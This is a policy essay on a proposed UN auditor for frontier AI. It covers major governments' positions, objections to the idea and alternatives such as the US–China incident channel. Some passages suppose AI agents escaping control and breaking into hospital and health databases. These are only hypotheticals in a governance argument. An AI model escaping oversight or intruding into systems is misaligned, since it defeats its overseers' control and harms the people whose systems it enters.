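China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In September he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, as Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports. China also wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). An incident-reporting system would fit these positions, and company audits might fit them too.

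In November, though, Fu warned the Council against "overstretching the concept of national security" and against using technological advantage to interfere in other countries' affairs (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). He was probably thinking of American restrictions on chip exports, but China could raise the same objection to a foreign inspector in a Chinese data center. China has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described as the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI.

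#### Russia

Russia accepts that the danger is real. In September 2025 one of its deputy ambassadors told the Council that an AI race could bring "existential risks, like the arms race", as TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reports. But a year later another deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls, and that talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to a summary of his speech in Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

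Under these conditions, an auditor could do very little. National control means that no international standard applies to a state that has not accepted it, and consensus would give every government a veto. In November 2026, around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). They were meeting under a convention that works by consensus.

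Russia does take part in the UN's discussions. Its foreign ministry gave special attention to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a December review of its AI diplomacy (Interfax, 2025). In a June position paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) said it attached great importance to discussing the subject internationally.

#### France and the United Kingdom

France is the most favorable permanent member. In September, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and create a global mechanism for governing AI. France also argued that AI belongs before the Council because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

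The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that the companies' warnings were right. He wants a single set of global safety standards and plans to pursue them through the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain's tone has changed since February 2025, when it, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, partly because it found the text unclear on global governance.

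Britain and France have not used their vetoes since 1989, so they would probably not block a report. But in the accounts of the September meeting, neither asked for auditors who would report to the Council.

#### Other governments

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022. Many smaller countries want rules, often because they fear being left behind or dominated. Sierra Leone told the Council in 2025 that a global framework should limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power. Panama asked for international regulation that would also guarantee equal access to AI. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". An auditor who reported only on security would meet only part of this demand, and these governments might want access to AI or training in return for their votes.

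Other states focus on war. Poland wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, and India called in November for human oversight (ANI's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026)). Liberia argued that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is the Council's business, but it also warned against regulating AI too heavily.

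The Council's membership is about to become less favorable, or at least less predictable. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on December 31, 2025, recognizing both AI's promise for peace and the risks of its irresponsible use. Slovenia left the Council that day. Denmark, Greece and Panama leave at the end of 2026, while Liberia stays for another year. Anyone who wants nine votes for a meeting in 2027 will have to seek support from several new members.

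| Government | What it has opposed | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Global governance and centralized control of AI | Dialogue, the channel with China, audits that companies arrange |
| China | Exclusive blocs, broad national-security claims, interference in internal affairs | A leading role for the UN, emergency response, public oversight of companies |
| Russia | Controls set above the national level | Intergovernmental talks by consensus |
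| France | Leaving AI without international rules | Common UN rules, safeguards and a global mechanism |
| United Kingdom | Leaving safety to the companies | Global standards, probably through the G20 |
| Liberia | Waiting for a disaster; too much or too little regulation | Council action on technology that affects war and stability |

These positions do not rule out small steps. Security Council Report proposed an informal expert group on technology in March, and Council members held the first meeting of such a group on November 18, though an informal group cannot bind anyone.

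### The objections

#### The countries with the most frontier AI hold vetoes

The veto largely rules out binding measures against OpenAI or DeepSeek, but it doesn't prevent a report or a debate, and the permanent members do not want to use it in every case. Fu called for firm action against terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs that misuse AI. If auditors found that a terrorist group was running a stolen model, all five permanent members might vote to cut off its access to computing power.

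Rivals can also agree when they fear the same thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked out the main nuclear non-proliferation treaty in the 1960s. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI is a threat "none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and Sam Altman appealed to similar moments in history. But the treaty is a less encouraging precedent than it sounds, because it let the two superpowers keep their own weapons and mainly restricted everyone else, whereas a finding about a frontier laboratory would restrict the powerful countries first.

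An escaped AI agent would be a harder case. Every government would want to stop it, but the developer's government would also want to avoid blame. Auditors could make agreement easier by first asking for help shutting the agent down and dealing with the developer's conduct later.

#### The UN lacks technical staff and money

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, after deep cuts. An institute the size of Britain's would cost roughly 2.5% of that, a large expense for an organization that is reducing its staff.

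The UN might not need to hire many people, because it could borrow AI testers as it borrows experts to investigate chemical attacks. A small permanent staff would choose the teams, protect the evidence and write the reports. They would need to understand the tests well enough to notice a bad one, so they could not all be diplomats.

Ryan Nabil makes a related objection in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He argues that AI poses such different problems in different fields that a single global agency is unlikely to handle them well, and that the UN should update its existing institutions. He is right about an agency for all of AI, but an auditor of security threats would have a much narrower job. Existing bodies could do some of it. For example, the chemical weapons inspectors could help judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

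#### Private companies are not members of the UN

The Charter binds governments, so neither UN organ can summon OpenAI as if it were a member state. But international inspectors regularly visit private companies. The OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, many of them commercial chemical plants. The companies let inspectors in because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges governments to pass laws requiring them to.

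Frontier AI has no such treaty, so the objection concerns consent by a few governments, especially that of the United States. The companies may be less of an obstacle. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, though OpenAI might not say the same after an adverse finding.

A second difficulty is deciding which government is responsible. A company might train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and serve customers in many others. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the patchwork of national rules can itself create or worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinator could help. Even if an auditor established who was running a system when it caused harm, governments would still have to agree on who was responsible for that harm.

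#### AI is not like nuclear material

Barrot compared AI with the atom in September, and critics have good reason to object. Nuclear inspectors count material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and inspectors can notice if that much disappears from a store.

Copying a model leaves the original on the server. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

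So the objection rules out accounting for models as if they were plutonium, but it applies much less to inventories of chips or audits of conduct. Medicines regulators, for example, check how a factory works rather than trying to track every pill.

The objection is strongest on timing. The Council could order a country to put stolen plutonium back under guard, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. A report about weak security is therefore far more useful before a theft than afterward.

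#### Rivals would use the reports against each other

The American government fears Chinese influence over international bodies, and China fears that its rivals will use security as a pretext. Each would look for ways to use a report against the other. Companies might also try to use it against competitors, since an adverse finding about one laboratory could lead its customers to switch to another.

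Auditors could limit this by applying the same tests on the same schedule to every developer above a certain size, whether or not a government had complained.

Even if auditors treated American and Chinese companies equally, they would have different evidence about each. American companies and their employees disclose more about failures, while Chinese companies release many of their strongest models for anyone to download and test. The reports might therefore include more about American companies' conduct and more about Chinese models' abilities, and each government could complain of bias with some justification.

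Even without a UN report, governments will use their own intelligence to accuse each other. The risk of misuse is therefore a weak argument against having reports, though it is a reason to design them carefully.

#### A referral without enforcement changes nothing

Much of the record supports this objection if the test is whether the accused government gave in. North Korea built its bomb after a referral, Syria's chemical attacks continued after investigators had blamed its government, and inspectors know less about Iran's nuclear program now than before the latest finding against it.

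But a report can also be useful to people other than the accused. When SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003, the World Health Organization had no power to make China disclose its cases. It issued a global alert in March and criticized China publicly. Much of the alert's value did not depend on anybody being punished, because hospitals in other countries could start isolating patients whatever China did. In April China dismissed its health minister and began to report more openly, and by July the outbreak was over. The alert was only one reason, since SARS patients usually became most infectious after they fell ill, which made the disease easier to contain.

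An urgent notice about AI could work similarly. A hospital that learns how rogue agents are getting into other hospitals' computers can fix the same vulnerability that afternoon, without waiting for the Security Council to decide who was at fault.

The case for findings about past conduct is weaker, and depends on whether somebody outside the UN can use them. Thailand reformed its aviation regulator because other countries had restricted its airlines. With AI, a European regulator might block a company from selling a model until it fixed the fault, an insurer might raise its premiums, or a victim might sue. None of them would have much power over an army or a secret state project with no customers.

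Reporting can also make things worse. An accused government may expel the auditors, and other governments may conclude from a long series of reports with no response that they can ignore the rules too. No one can be sure what North Korea or Syria would have done if nobody had reported them. On balance, the claim that reporting helps without enforcement is convincing for warnings, plausible for findings about companies that need foreign customers, and doubtful for military programs.

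### The alternatives

#### The US–China arrangement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on AI risks during Xi's visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026. The published terms are short:

- The two governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November 2026.
- They will set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

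The quoted terms do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or let either side check what the other says. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the terms do not clearly require either government to do either.

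This arrangement still has some advantages over a UN report. It connects the two governments that matter most, a message could arrive within minutes, and neither side has to persuade nine Council members to hold a meeting. A government may also admit more in private. For example, American diplomats could warn their Chinese counterparts about an escaped agent without describing the security weakness involved to 191 other countries.

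But a channel only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), makes a sensible case in its title. Regular dialogue outside a crisis would probably do more for the channel than better wording.

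The larger gap is that the channel excludes every other country. It gives Australia, for example, no right to hear about an American agent in Australia's health database. It might not even have covered the July break-in, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies and the terms don't specify whether the United States would have to tell China about a domestic accident.

#### The network of national institutes

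Ten members formally launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. In 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had also dropped the word from its name a few months earlier.

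The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their results. They learned that small differences in method can change the outcome. An international auditor would depend on this work, because without agreed methods, American and Chinese testers could honestly examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

The network has the technical staff that the UN lacks, and some of its members can test models before release. But it does not make formal findings or refer cases to anyone. Its members are also government bodies, so the American institute could hardly publish a damaging report on an American company if the White House told it not to.

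#### Coalitions of willing states

A coalition like the one that monitors North Korea could start auditing as soon as its members agreed, and it could restrict sales by companies that refused an audit. If the European Union, Japan and Britain joined, few American companies would want to lose access to those markets.

Such a group would have trouble convincing countries outside it. Fu told the Council that exclusive circles split technical standards and leave AI systems incompatible. His argument suits China's interests, but the worry is reasonable. It applies equally to the new organization in Shanghai if Western governments stay away. One group might then certify a model that the other had banned.

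Britain's plan for the G20 avoids part of this problem, since the United States, China, Russia and India are all members. The G20 also works by consensus, so the standards may be vague. It has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, and most governments have no seat of their own.

| Arrangement | What it does better than a UN audit | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Fast and private contact between the two leading AI powers | Tells other countries nothing; no verification |
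| Network of institutes | Skilled testers and comparable methods | No findings or referrals; China was not a founding member |
| Coalition of willing states | Can start soon and use its members' markets | Outsiders may reject it; rival groups may set rival standards |
| G20 | Includes the main AI powers in a small group | Consensus; no staff to check compliance |

### Could any of these feed a UN report?

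The network of institutes is the most promising source of such a report. Its members could test a model jointly, write down the method and result, and have one of their governments send the report to both UN organs. They would not need a new treaty, and if the model was already public, they would not need permission from the United States. Singapore might be a good country to send the report, because it works closely with the West and has good relations with China.

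The testers should include someone from outside the network, ideally from China. China would find it much harder to reject a result that a Chinese laboratory had reproduced, as would the United States if an American laboratory had reproduced a result on a Chinese model. Both governments could let their scientists repeat a test without accepting global governance.

The US–China channel is a poor source of detailed evidence, since both governments would stop using it if they expected their messages to reach the Council. They could still agree to pass on a bare warning when an incident threatened other countries, without saying where it began. They could also publish how many notices they exchanged each year, so that other governments would know whether the channel was in use.

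A coalition could send its findings to the UN at any time. Other countries would take its reports more seriously if it examined its own members' laboratories first. If Britain and France criticized a British or French developer in one report, India or Brazil might decide that their next report, about a Chinese company, deserved to be read.

Some of these efforts may come together at the UN anyway. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not leading the global discussion on AI but has not been excluded from it either. The Council's new expert group could hear from the institutes informally, and the Assembly could recommend their test methods to all its members. The United States might object to both, though opposing methods that its own institute had helped to write would be awkward.
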